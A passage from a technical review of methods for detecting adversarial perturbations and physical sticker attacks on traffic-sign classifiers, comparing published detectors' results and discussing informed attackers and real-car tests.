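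Xu and colleagues credit this linear explanation to Ian Goodfellow's team. It implies that larger images should be easier to attack, because they have more values to change. Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) found in *VisionGuard* that attacks succeeded more easily on datasets with larger images, but those datasets also had different classifiers and numbers of classes.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in a single step, moving each colour value by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that raised softmax confidence in Kalita and Singh's tests, takes many smaller steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label with a chosen margin. A detector that works against one of these attacks can fail against another.

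### Comparing outputs before and after a transformation

An adversarial perturbation depends on thousands of tiny changes that all push the classifier's output in the same direction. Mild compression or blurring alters many of these changes, and the wrong class may then no longer score highest. The evidence for a correct label usually includes larger features, such as the shape of a road sign, which remain after mild compression or blurring.

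Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, simplifies the image with several filters. One reduces the number of colour levels, another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and a third averages similar patches. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the colour filter rounds each pixel to 0 (black) or 1 (white). A pixel that started at 0.1 comes out black even if an attacker has raised it by 0.3.

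The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on each squeezed version. For each version, it adds up the absolute differences between that version's class probabilities and the original's, and it uses the largest total as its score. The score ranges from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when all the probability moves from one class to another. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of them scored above it.

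Kantaros and colleagues' detector, VisionGuard, follows the same plan with one transformation, usually JPEG compression at a quality setting of 92%. It compares the two softmax outputs, p and q, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = p_1 ln(p_1/q_1) + p_2 ln(p_2/q_2) + … + p_n ln(p_n/q_n).

The divergence is 0 when p and q are identical. Its value depends on which output comes first, so VisionGuard computes it both ways and takes the smaller result. The table below shows both scores for three invented images, each with only three plausible classes.

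| Image and label | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Sum of differences | VisionGuard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign, labelled "stop" | stop 0.95, yield 0.04, no entry 0.01 | 0.93, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Perturbed stop sign, labelled "speed limit 80" | speed limit 80 0.90, stop 0.08, yield 0.02 | 0.30, 0.65, 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Clean but distant 80 km/h sign, labelled "speed limit 60" | speed limit 60 0.85, speed limit 80 0.14, speed limit 50 0.01 | 0.83, 0.16, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

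For the perturbed sign, the divergence in one order is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.30) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.65) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.05), which is 0.99 − 0.17 − 0.02 = 0.80. In the other order it is 1.08. Any threshold between 0.004 and 0.80 would detect the attack and accept the clean stop sign, but it would also accept the distant sign, whose label is wrong.

The transformation must not change the image's true class, as Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*. In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) mirrored each image from left to right and again measured the divergence between the outputs. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, this detected Carlini-Wagner attacks with an AUROC close to 1. Mirroring doesn't change the class of a dog, but it is unsuitable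 for some road signs because it turns "turn left" into "turn right" and makes digits meaningless.

Feature squeezing detected 98% of successful attacks on MNIST with 4% false alarms, 85% on CIFAR-10 with 5%, and 86% on ImageNet with 8%. These are averages, and the detection rate varied widely between attacks. The table shows results on CIFAR-10. It gives the detection rate for feature squeezing and the AUROC for VisionGuard, so only the order of the rows can be compared between the two columns.

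| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Feature squeezing, detection rate | VisionGuard, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one large step) | 21% | 0.77–0.84 |
| PGD or a close relative (many small steps) | 55% | 0.89–0.94 |
| JSMA (large changes to a few pixels) | 84–89% | 0.94 |
| Carlini-Wagner (smallest change) | 98–100% | 0.85–0.87 |

Both detectors did worst against FGSM, even though it is the oldest and crudest of the four attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect that its perturbations are too large for the filters to remove. VisionGuard's results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation, since its AUROC against FGSM fell from 0.84 to 0.77 as ε rose from 0.01 to 0.2. On ImageNet, however, the AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.998, so perturbation size cannot fully explain the detectors' weakness against FGSM.

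VisionGuard's score barely distinguished images with random noise from clean ones (AUROC 0.45 to 0.55), so dust on the lens or a grainy sensor should not cause many false alarms. Its running time grew with image size, from 2 milliseconds on MNIST to 80 on ImageNet. At ten frames a second, 80 milliseconds would take up most of the 100 milliseconds between frames, although a cropped traffic sign is much smaller than an ImageNet picture and should take less time.

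### Distance from the class averages

Another approach needs no altered copy of the image. It checks whether the network's features resemble those of clean training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start by computing the average feature list μ_c for each class c. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes, which records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. For a new image with features f, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

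d_c² = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

The monitor uses the distance to the nearest class as its score. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives more weight to deviations in features that usually vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4. An image that is 4 away from the class average in only the first feature has a squared distance of 16, while an image that is 4 away in only the second has a squared distance of 1. Euclidean distance would treat the two images alike.

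Lee and colleagues repeat the calculation at several layers and take a weighted sum of the results. They set the weights by fitting a simple classifier to clean and attacked images, so their detector, unlike feature squeezing, needs examples of attacks. Weights fitted to FGSM also worked against other attacks. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to reject 5% of normal images, the detector caught 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method.

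Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, had already built a detector that reads internal values by recording which units in a late layer exceed set levels. Adversarial images with high confidence in the wrong label produced more abnormal patterns and were easier to detect than images that had only just crossed the decision boundary. The latter had low confidence, so Lu and colleagues added a confidence check to catch them. A monitor that combines feature patterns with softmax confidence is therefore harder to evade with either kind of image.

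### The size of the neighbourhood with the same label

Feature squeezing and VisionGuard test the label at one or a few points near the image. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) considers every nearby point. It defines the robustness radius of an image as the largest η for which no change of up to η per colour value alters the label. This is the same kind of bound as ε, but it describes how much change the network tolerates around one image, whether or not anyone has attacked that image.

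Liu and colleagues find the radius by repeatedly halving a range that starts as 0 to 0.256. At each step, a verification program tries to prove that the label is constant within the midpoint distance of the image. If it succeeds, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. An exact proof took 11 seconds per query even on a network with only 100 units, so they switched to a faster method that sometimes fails to prove a true statement and can therefore underestimate the radius. On the small network, its non-zero results were between 44% and 100% of the exact radius. A monitor with a fixed threshold needs only one query per image, at the threshold distance.

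The table shows average radii from the faster method for two networks, with ten images in each category. HopSkipJump is an attack that needs only the network's labels.

| Images | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, correct label | 0.0175 | 0.0017 |
| Clean, wrong label | 0.0064 | 0.0009 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0.0055 | 0.0017 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0021 | 0.0003 |
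| HopSkipJump | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |

On MNIST, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 3% to 4% of correctly labelled images, at least 95% of FGSM images, and every image from the other two attacks. On CIFAR-10, FGSM images had the same average radius as correctly labelled ones, so the monitor could hardly distinguish them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the CIFAR-10 network's low accuracy of 74%, but the attack itself may also explain it. FGSM always uses its full ε, which may carry an image well past the boundary into the interior of the wrong class, where the label is stable again. The MNIST results support this explanation, since the larger FGSM attack left a larger radius. Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump aim for the smallest change and tend to stop near the boundary. Detectors that test how fragile a label is are therefore likely to be weaker against attacks that overshoot the boundary.

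The method is also far from practical for a car. A radius of 0.0017 is less than half of one colour level, so for a typical correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image the program could not guarantee that the label would stay the same after a change of one level. Each query on that network took 1.7 seconds on a desktop processor. Liu and colleagues add that more accurate CIFAR-10 networks generally contain layer types that verification programs of the time could not handle.

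### The likelihood of the pixels

The last family ignores the label and estimates how probable the image itself is. Gasimov (2026), in *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tests this approach on traffic signs. A normalizing flow is a network that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers through a series of reversible steps. Training adjusts the steps until the lists for clean images follow a standard bell curve in every position. The log-likelihood of an image x is then

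ln p(x) = ln p_Z(g(x)) + ln |det(∂g/∂x)|,

where g(x) is the list of numbers and p_Z is its density under the bell curves. The last term corrects for how much g stretches or compresses the space around x. The monitor's score is −ln p(x), which is high for improbable images.

Suppose an image had just one colour value, and clean images averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The flow would be g(x) = (x − 0.5)/0.1. This stretches distances tenfold, so the last term is ln 10, or 2.30. A value of 0.5 becomes 0 and scores −1.38, while 0.8 becomes 3 and scores 3.12. With a full image, the flow can also use some values to predict others. In Gasimov's version, each step leaves half of the values unchanged and uses them to compute a shift and a scaling for the other half. Neighbouring pixels in a clean photograph tend to be similar, and adversarial noise disturbs that pattern.

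Gasimov trained one flow on pixels alone and another on pixels and features from the monitored classifier, using only clean images for both. The tests covered GTSRB, LISA, DFG (a Slovenian collection with 200 classes), and Synset (a synthetic collection), with six classifiers and three attacks for each dataset. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, and APGD, a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives the average AUROC against APGD over the six classifiers. The last column shows how often the pixel-only flow scored higher than the combined one across all three attacks.

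| Dataset | Pixels only | Pixels and features | Mahalanobis distance | Softmax confidence | Wins for pixels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 18 of 18 |
| LISA | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 3 of 18 |
| DFG | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 3 of 18 |
| Synset | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 9 of 18 |

Both flows did far better than softmax confidence, which was no better than chance on two datasets. Gasimov concludes that the pixel model is strictly superior to the combined one, but the results support this only for GTSRB. Across all four datasets, the combined model scored higher in 39 of 72 comparisons, and on DFG it led by an average of more than six points against APGD.

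Gasimov attributes the supposed failure of the combined model to a "semantic alignment paradox". A successful attack pushes the classifier's features towards those that are normal for the wrong class. The flow has learned that such features are common, so it gives them a high likelihood, which masks the noise in the pixels. In support, Gasimov reports that detection got worse when the features came from deeper layers, where they relate more closely to the class.

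This may be part of the explanation, but the evidence is thin. Mahalanobis distance also uses the classifier's features, and it detected the attacks fairly well, so the features cannot have looked entirely normal. Lu and colleagues found that confident attacks produced more abnormal features, which is close to the opposite. Gasimov offers a simpler reason, that extra features give the flow many more dimensions to model with the same amount of training data. Deeper layers usually have more channels (separate feature maps), so this would explain their worse results too. It also fits the exceptions on LISA and DFG. All six cases where the pixel model did better there came from the same classifier, which had 100 channels in the layer used, compared with 24 to 64 for the others.

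The pixel model is clearly faster. On LISA images it added 0.3 milliseconds to each classifier's running time, for example from 0.62 to 0.92 for ResNet18, a widely used network. With features included, total times ranged from 4.6 to 22 milliseconds, largely because the computation for one operation in the flow grows with the square of the number of channels. Five of the six combined monitors would fit within the 16.7 milliseconds available per frame at 60 frames a second, although Gasimov argues that the added time rules out real-time use. Gasimov used high-end graphics processors, so these times would probably be longer on a car's computer.

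Gasimov names two main limits. All the attacks were digital, and a sticker might leave the overall pixel statistics almost unchanged. The attacker also knew nothing about the monitor. A further limit is that the thesis uses large perturbations. Its ε of 0.1, about 25 levels out of 255, is three times the largest budget in Kalita and Singh's tests. Noise that strong should be easy for a pixel model to detect, so the high scores may not carry over to smaller perturbations.

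### Ordinary mistakes on clean images

An image's pixel likelihood is the same whatever label the classifier gives it. If two classifiers disagree about an image, at least one is wrong, but the likelihood cannot show which. A rare image may get both a high anomaly score and a wrong label, so the score can correlate with error, but the flow should score a clear picture of a "60" as normal even if the network reads it as "80". Mahalanobis distance, like Shin and Kim's CANARY, misses mistakes whose features are typical of the wrong class.

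Tests of fragility miss mistakes that persist when the image is altered slightly. The distant 80 km/h sign in the worked example got the lowest VisionGuard score of the three images. Compression could not restore a digit that was too small for the camera to resolve, so the network classified the sign the same way before and after compression.

An adversarial-perturbation detector can raise an alarm on an image that the classifier labels correctly. In Gasimov's tests, ResNet18 kept 71% accuracy on the LISA signs under FGSM, so the model still labeled most of the attacked images correctly. If the detector is used to signal classification errors, an alarm on one of these images is a false alarm, even though it correctly detects the attack.

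Even so, many ordinary mistakes are fragile, and a few experiments have measured how many of them these detectors catch. The survey by Schotschneider and colleagues lists the robustness-radius monitor as detecting only adversarial samples, but Liu and colleagues also tested it on errors on clean images. On MNIST, the threshold that rejected 3% to 4% of correct labels also rejected 75% to 80% of wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 0.014 caught at least 95% of the errors, with 13% to 16% false alarms.

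This is better than one might expect from an attack detector, but the absolute numbers are less impressive. The network was 98.62% accurate, so it would mislabel 138 of 10,000 clean images. At the lower threshold, the monitor would catch a little over 100 of these errors and reject at least 300 correct labels. Many of the same errors would probably also have low softmax confidence, because the leading logits are nearly equal close to a boundary, so a confidence threshold could catch them with almost no extra computation. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, the average radius for wrong labels was still about half that for correct ones.

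Bahat and colleagues used the divergence between a classifier's outputs for an image and its mirror image to detect both attacks and ordinary mistakes. This score separated correct labels from attacks better than from ordinary mistakes. For ordinary mistakes, they therefore added a second network, which takes the logits for several transformed versions of the image and learns from labelled examples to predict whether the classifier is wrong. They recommend this more complex detector only where there is no attacker, since an attacker could learn to exploit it.

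VisionGuard's ImageNet results are poor evidence about how well it detects ordinary mistakes, because they probably do not follow the paper's stated definition of a positive. Kantaros and colleagues write that they counted misclassified clean images as positives, along with all attacked images, including those on which the attack failed. Their ImageNet classifier was 73.4% accurate, so with one attacked copy of every image, about a fifth of the positives would be ordinary mistakes. The overall AUROC of 0.998 that they report for the largest FGSM attack would then require an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the ordinary mistakes alone. That is hard to believe, given that softmax confidence reached about 0.85 on unusual ImageNet images in Shin and Kim's tests and that Bahat and colleagues found ordinary mistakes harder to detect than attacks.

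*AdvCheck* (2023) reports the most favourable result. Its detector uses the local gradient, a measure of how strongly the network responds to small changes to the image. The test included 500 images that a network had misclassified without any attack and 500 more with simulated weather. Existing attack detectors caught about 70% of these on average, and *AdvCheck*'s caught up to 97%. *AdvCheck* attributes this to the similarity between the local gradients of ordinary mistakes and those of adversarial images. But the comparison sets an average against a best case, and it uses detection rates, which any detector can raise by lowering its threshold. The weather images may also have more in common with adversarial images than real fog or rain would, because they came from DeepXplore, a testing tool that searches for changes that make networks fail.

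## Do perturbation detectors hold up on real signs and against informed attackers?

Some detectors still work when the perturbation is a set of stickers on a real sign, but the results vary widely from sign to sign. Most published detectors do badly against an informed attacker, who knows which detector is in use and tries to fool it and the classifier together. An attacker on the road usually knows less, and many attacks that fool a researcher's own network have no effect on a commercial car.

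### Stickers on a stop sign

Digital attacks change thousands of colour values by amounts too small to see. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) explains why an attacker who can alter only the sign itself needs a different method. A camera may not register very faint changes, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker cannot control the background. The same pattern also has to work as the distance, angle and light change. Physical attacks therefore tend to be visible and confined to part of the sign, and the attacker hopes that people will mistake them for graffiti.

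Eykholt and colleagues tested two small classifiers. LISA-CNN classified 17 common US signs with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN was 95.7% accurate on German signs, with US stop signs substituted for German stop signs. They put black and white stickers on a stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away. LISA-CNN labelled it "speed limit 45" in all 15 pictures, and GTSRB-CNN labelled it "speed limit 80" in 12. When they filmed from a car approaching at up to 32 km/h, LISA-CNN gave the attacker's chosen label in 84.8% of the sampled frames and GTSRB-CNN in 87.5%.

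The two networks differed much more in their confidence. LISA-CNN's confidence in "speed limit 45" averaged 62% and never exceeded 79%, while GTSRB-CNN's confidence in "speed limit 80" averaged 90%. A monitor that rejected every label below 80% would have caught all 15 of LISA-CNN's errors, but only 2 of the 13 made by GTSRB-CNN (which also produced one "keep right"). A confidence threshold that catches a sticker attack on one network can therefore miss a similar attack on another.

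These success rates come from favourable conditions. The researchers cropped each sign by hand to match the images they had used to design the stickers. With random crops, LISA-CNN gave a wrong label in 90% of cases and the attacker's chosen label in about 70%. For GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 100% and about 60%.

Newer physical attacks have similar limits. The attack in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) adds a pattern along the edge of the sign. Printed copies fooled GTSRB-CNN from various distances and angles, but they were on A4 paper, which is much smaller than a road sign. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) found that getting a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign was the hardest of its three scenarios, probably because the two signs look so different.

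### Why the success rates did not carry over to commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) tested four recent car models from best-selling US brands to find out how general such attacks are.

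Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks, including a version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. All three were hiding attacks, which are meant to stop the system from detecting a sign. Because the software in commercial cars is secret, they designed the stickers on two public networks and hoped that the effect would transfer to the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two networks, that made 30 combinations, and they tested each one in three drives past the sign.

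In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign on every run. In the other two, which involved the same car and the stop sign, the attack worked on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar networks.

Wang and colleagues think that one major cause is a design they call spatial memorisation. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, even when it had been out of sight for a minute, and dropped it only after driving past its position. A hiding attack on such a car must succeed at every moment of the approach, while an appearing attack, which makes the system detect a sign that is not there, has to succeed only once.

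Suppose that an approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that an attack works in each stretch with probability x, independently of the others. Then

hiding succeeds with probability x^m, and appearing with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m.

With x = 0.8 and m = 4, hiding succeeds 41% of the time and appearing 99.8%. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to attacks on public networks. Their copy of Eykholt and colleagues' attack, designed with full knowledge of the network, hid a stop sign in 57% of frames on average, but they estimated that it would succeed over a whole approach to the sign only 7% of the time.

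Memorisation cannot fully explain the cars' resistance, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on the stop sign, while the car that was fooled twice had it. Differences between the public and commercial networks probably mattered as well. The slow test speed may also have made signs harder to hide than they would be on a road. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, so the last 50 metres took about 22 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph. They also did not test attacks that make a classifier mistake one sign for another, which are the ones its monitor most needs to catch.

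Appearing attacks have since succeeded much more often. Ma, Wang and colleagues (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, 2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble adverts or street art but that sign recognisers mistake for signs. Two commercial systems displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. The 6.67% figure is therefore good evidence about one kind of attack on 2023 and 2024 cars, but not evidence that commercial systems are safe from physical attacks in general.

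### Voting over the frames of a video

A car photographs the same sign many times as it approaches, so a monitor can base its decision on several images. Kaur and colleagues tested whether this helps. They filmed clean and stickered stop, yield and 35 mph signs with a smartphone at 30 frames a second, starting about 15 metres away. The stickers followed Eykholt and colleagues' method, and the classifiers were again LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. A detector classified each frame as clean or adversarial, and a majority vote over the most recent frames gave the final verdict.

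The study compared three detectors: a version of VisionGuard that changes brightness instead of applying JPEG compression, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, and an entropy-based detector. The entropy-based detector smooths the image by an amount that depends on how varied its pixel values are, then raises an alarm if the label changes.

Kaur and colleagues report "accuracy", which is the share of frames a detector flags when the sign is attacked, and the share it does not flag when the sign is clean. This measure does not depend on whether the classifier labelled the sign correctly. For example, LISA-CNN still labelled the attacked yield sign correctly in 22% of frames, and flagging those frames counts as correct detection.

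The table shows all the results converted to the percentage of frames flagged. A good detector has a high percentage for attacked signs and a low one for clean signs.

| Detector | Classifier and sign | Attacked, single frame | Attacked, 30-frame vote | Attacked, all frames so far | Clean, single frame | Clean, all frames so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionGuard | LISA-CNN, stop | 97.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 12.6 | 7.0 |
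| VisionGuard | LISA-CNN, 35 mph | 95.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 14.6 | 1.4 |
| VisionGuard | LISA-CNN, yield | 86.3 | 90.2 | 83.3 | 7.4 | 0 |
| VisionGuard | GTSRB-CNN, stop | 77.2 | 88.7 | 97.2 | 14.2 | 7.0 |
| Mahalanobis | LISA-CNN, stop | 83.7 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Mahalanobis | LISA-CNN, 35 mph | 82.2 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 28.0 | 0.8 |
| Mahalanobis | LISA-CNN, yield | 34.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
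| Mahalanobis | GTSRB-CNN, stop | 48.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 26.2 | 16.4 |
| Entropy-based | LISA-CNN, stop | 92.7 | 99.7 | 100 | 13.2 | 6.2 |
| Entropy-based | LISA-CNN, 35 mph | 34.0 | 26.6 | 11.2 | 51.8 | 59.6 |
| Entropy-based | LISA-CNN, yield | 68.5 | 72.7 | 77.2 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Entropy-based | GTSRB-CNN, stop | 86.0 | 93.8 | 98.3 | 8.8 | 0.4 |

VisionGuard was the most consistent of the three detectors, helped by a threshold that Kaur and colleagues chose using photographs of signs attacked in the same way. They also used such photographs to choose the Mahalanobis detector's threshold. The entropy-based detector was excellent on stop signs, but on the 35 mph sign it flagged clean frames more often than attacked ones, and voting made this worse.

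A short calculation shows why. Suppose a detector judges each frame correctly with probability p, independently of the other frames. A vote over three frames is right if all three judgements are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Subtracting p gives the gain over a single frame:

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The first two factors are positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the gain is positive if p is above 0.5 and negative if it is below. Voting over more frames moves the result closer to 100% or 0%. The next table applies this to the entropy-based detector on attacked signs. Kaur and colleagues used windows of 3, 10 and 30 frames, but the table uses 3, 11 and 31 to avoid ties.

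| Frames in the vote | Stop, if independent | Stop, measured | 35 mph, if independent | 35 mph, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 94.7% | 27% | 31% |
| 10 or 11 | over 99.9% | 97.5% | 13% | 33% |
| 30 or 31 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 3% | 26.6% |
| All so far | about 100% | 100% | about 0% | 11.2% |

The measured values move in the predicted directions, but much more slowly. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a detector that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next. The Mahalanobis detector is an extreme case. It flagged about a third of the attacked yield frames whatever the window. This would happen if it flagged nearly every frame in a third of the videos and almost none in the others, because voting cannot correct a mistake that lasts for the whole video.

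Kaur and colleagues also prove that a vote over independent frames beats a single frame if p is above 0.5 and the number of frames is greater than

2 ln(2/(1 − p)) / (2p − 1)².

This comes to about 9 frames for p = 0.9 and 80 for p = 0.6. The values printed beside the paper's graph are half as large, apparently because they omit the factor of 2. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, since three independent frames already help. In practice, the assumption of independence is a bigger problem than the number of frames.

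The detectors are fairly fast. On a server processor, VisionGuard took 0.018 seconds per image, the Mahalanobis detector 0.023 and the entropy-based detector 0.049. The vote added about 0.00001 seconds. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 0.033 seconds, so VisionGuard and the Mahalanobis detector could each check every frame, and the entropy-based detector could check every second frame.

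At normal driving speed, however, a car would record less video. The videos lasted 12 seconds on average and covered 15 metres, which is about walking pace. At 50 km/h, a car covers that distance in 1.1 seconds and records only 32 frames. It may detect the sign from further away, but the results for "all frames so far" are probably optimistic for normal driving. A car that memorises a sign's first label would also need the monitor to be correct early, when there are few frames to vote over.

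### Attackers who know the monitor

Kaur and colleagues' stickers targeted only the classifier. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes a new detector, calls this the limited-knowledge setting, in which the attacker has full access to the classifier but does not know about the detector. In the perfect-knowledge setting, the attacker knows about both and tries to fool both. Security researchers usually insist on this harder test because a defence may fail once attackers learn how it works.

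Detectors have a poor record against informed attackers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past all ten detection methods they re-examined. Several failed even against attackers who knew nothing about the detector. The methods separated adversarial images from natural ones using properties that turned out not to be intrinsic to adversarial images.

Developers responded by testing against informed attackers themselves, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences whose developers had attempted such tests. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so they had to tailor each evaluation to the defence. A detector's survival against a standard set of attacks therefore does not show that it can withstand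 an informed attacker. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews this history and concludes that no current defence offers a satisfactory combination of scalability, guarantees and practical robustness.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a more recent detector, which uses a second network trained on attacks aimed at both that network and the classifier. The detector rejects the classifier's label if the second network gives that label too low a probability. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it against informed attackers on three collections of small images, none of them traffic signs, with thresholds set for about 5% false alarms.

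When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, the monitor missed between 51% and 58% of the attacks that fooled the classifier. Its AUROC was about 0.80. Confidence scores, energy and Mahalanobis distance did substantially worse under the same kind of direct attack.

The results were much worse for attacks limited by the Euclidean size of the whole change, which the training had not included. On two of the three datasets, about 95% of these attacks got through. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.65, which is above chance, but at a 5% false alarm rate the monitor caught only 2.7% of the attacks, fewer than the 5% that random alarms would catch. An AUROC above chance therefore does not guarantee that a monitor is useful at the threshold an application needs.

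On the third collection, only 38% got through. The limit on the perturbation's Euclidean size may partly explain this. It was the same for all three collections, but this collection's images are larger, so the same total change had to cover more pixels.

### Why detection may be almost as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021; conference version 2022) proves that detecting an attack is closer in difficulty to labelling the attacked image correctly than many researchers had assumed. Anyone with a detector that withstands every change up to size ε can use it to build a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2, although the classifier may be impractically slow.

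A detector works up to 8 levels on a given clean image if it accepts the image with the right label and either rejects or correctly labels every version altered by up to 8 levels. Say an attacker alters the image by at most 4 levels. The new classifier runs this detector on the altered image and uses the label if the detector accepts it. Otherwise, it searches all images within 4 levels of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

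The search always succeeds, because the original clean image is within 4 levels and the detector accepts it. The classifier may find a different image first, but that image is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the resulting label is still correct. The construction is impractical because the search may have to cover an enormous number of images. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power.

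This gives a way to check whether a detector's results are plausible. Lee and colleagues' results for Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier that is right at least 81% of the time under any change of up to 10 levels. The best classifier Tramèr found reached 59%. Xu and colleagues' results for feature squeezing on ImageNet would imply 67%, compared with 54% for the best known classifier. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known. Most of their developers had tested only a fixed set of attacks, so the most likely explanation is that stronger attacks would have produced much lower scores.

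The proof does not rule out detection, and better robust classifiers should make better detectors possible. Detectors can also cope with changes twice as large as robust classifiers can. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier was provably right on 39% of images for changes up to 4 levels, and a detector reached 37% for changes up to 8. It may also be possible to build very slow classifiers that are much more robust than fast ones, which would make a strong detector less surprising. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely but has no proof.

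The proof does not cover stickers, which is its most important gap for traffic signs. It relies on distances adding up, so that two changes of 4 levels make a change of at most 8. This fails for patches, which researchers usually measure by the number of adjoining pixels they cover, because two small patches in opposite corners of a sign do not make one patch of twice the size. Detecting stickers could therefore be much easier than labelling stickered signs correctly, or just as hard.

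### How much does an attacker on the road know?

It is arguably unrealistic to assume that attackers have perfect knowledge. A person with a sheet of stickers cannot inspect a car's software or control the light or the camera angle, and may not know that a monitor exists. Wang and colleagues' results support this argument. Their attackers had no access to the commercial systems, and 28 of 30 attempts failed.

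Secrecy is a weak defence, though. Eykholt and colleagues argue that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close approximation of a car's network, and they warn against relying on the physical environment to disrupt attacks. Cars of the same model presumably run similar software, so an attacker who finds one sign that works could use it against many cars. The two stickered signs that fooled a commercial car did so every time they were tested.

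Ma and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against the reply, because their false signs fooled commercial systems without inside knowledge. They also tested several existing defences on a public sign recogniser. With one tool for finding adversarial patches, the recogniser still detected 97% of real signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time. Another tool reduced the attack's success to 44%, but the recogniser then detected only 4% of real signs. Ma and colleagues attribute this to how natural their pictures look, which leaves little for a patch detector to find. Compression and blurring, the kind of filters used in feature squeezing, helped only partly, even at high strength.

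Wang and colleagues tested cars without a separate monitor, Kaur and colleagues tested monitors against stickers designed to fool only the classifier, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested an informed attacker only on digital images. None of them tested a sticker designed to fool both a sign classifier and its monitor, filmed from a car at normal speed. Until someone does, a manufacturer has better grounds for using a perturbation detector against known attacks than for relying on it to stop an attacker who has studied the car.

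## How is a saliency map turned into an error signal, and what has it caught?

To use a saliency map, a monitor has to reduce it to a single score. In simulated driving, such scores have predicted most steering failures, though with many false alarms. The evidence on classifiers is more limited, but it suggests that maps can reveal an error when the network relied on the wrong part of the image. They are much less useful when the network relied on the relevant part but misclassified it.

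### Three ways to make a map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, measured how strongly each pixel affects the logit of a chosen class. For very small changes to the image, the logit behaves almost like a weighted sum of the colour values. The weights are the gradient of the logit, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. For each pixel, the map uses the largest of the three colour weights and ignores its sign:

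M_ij = max(|∂z/∂r_ij|, |∂z/∂g_ij|, |∂z/∂b_ij|),

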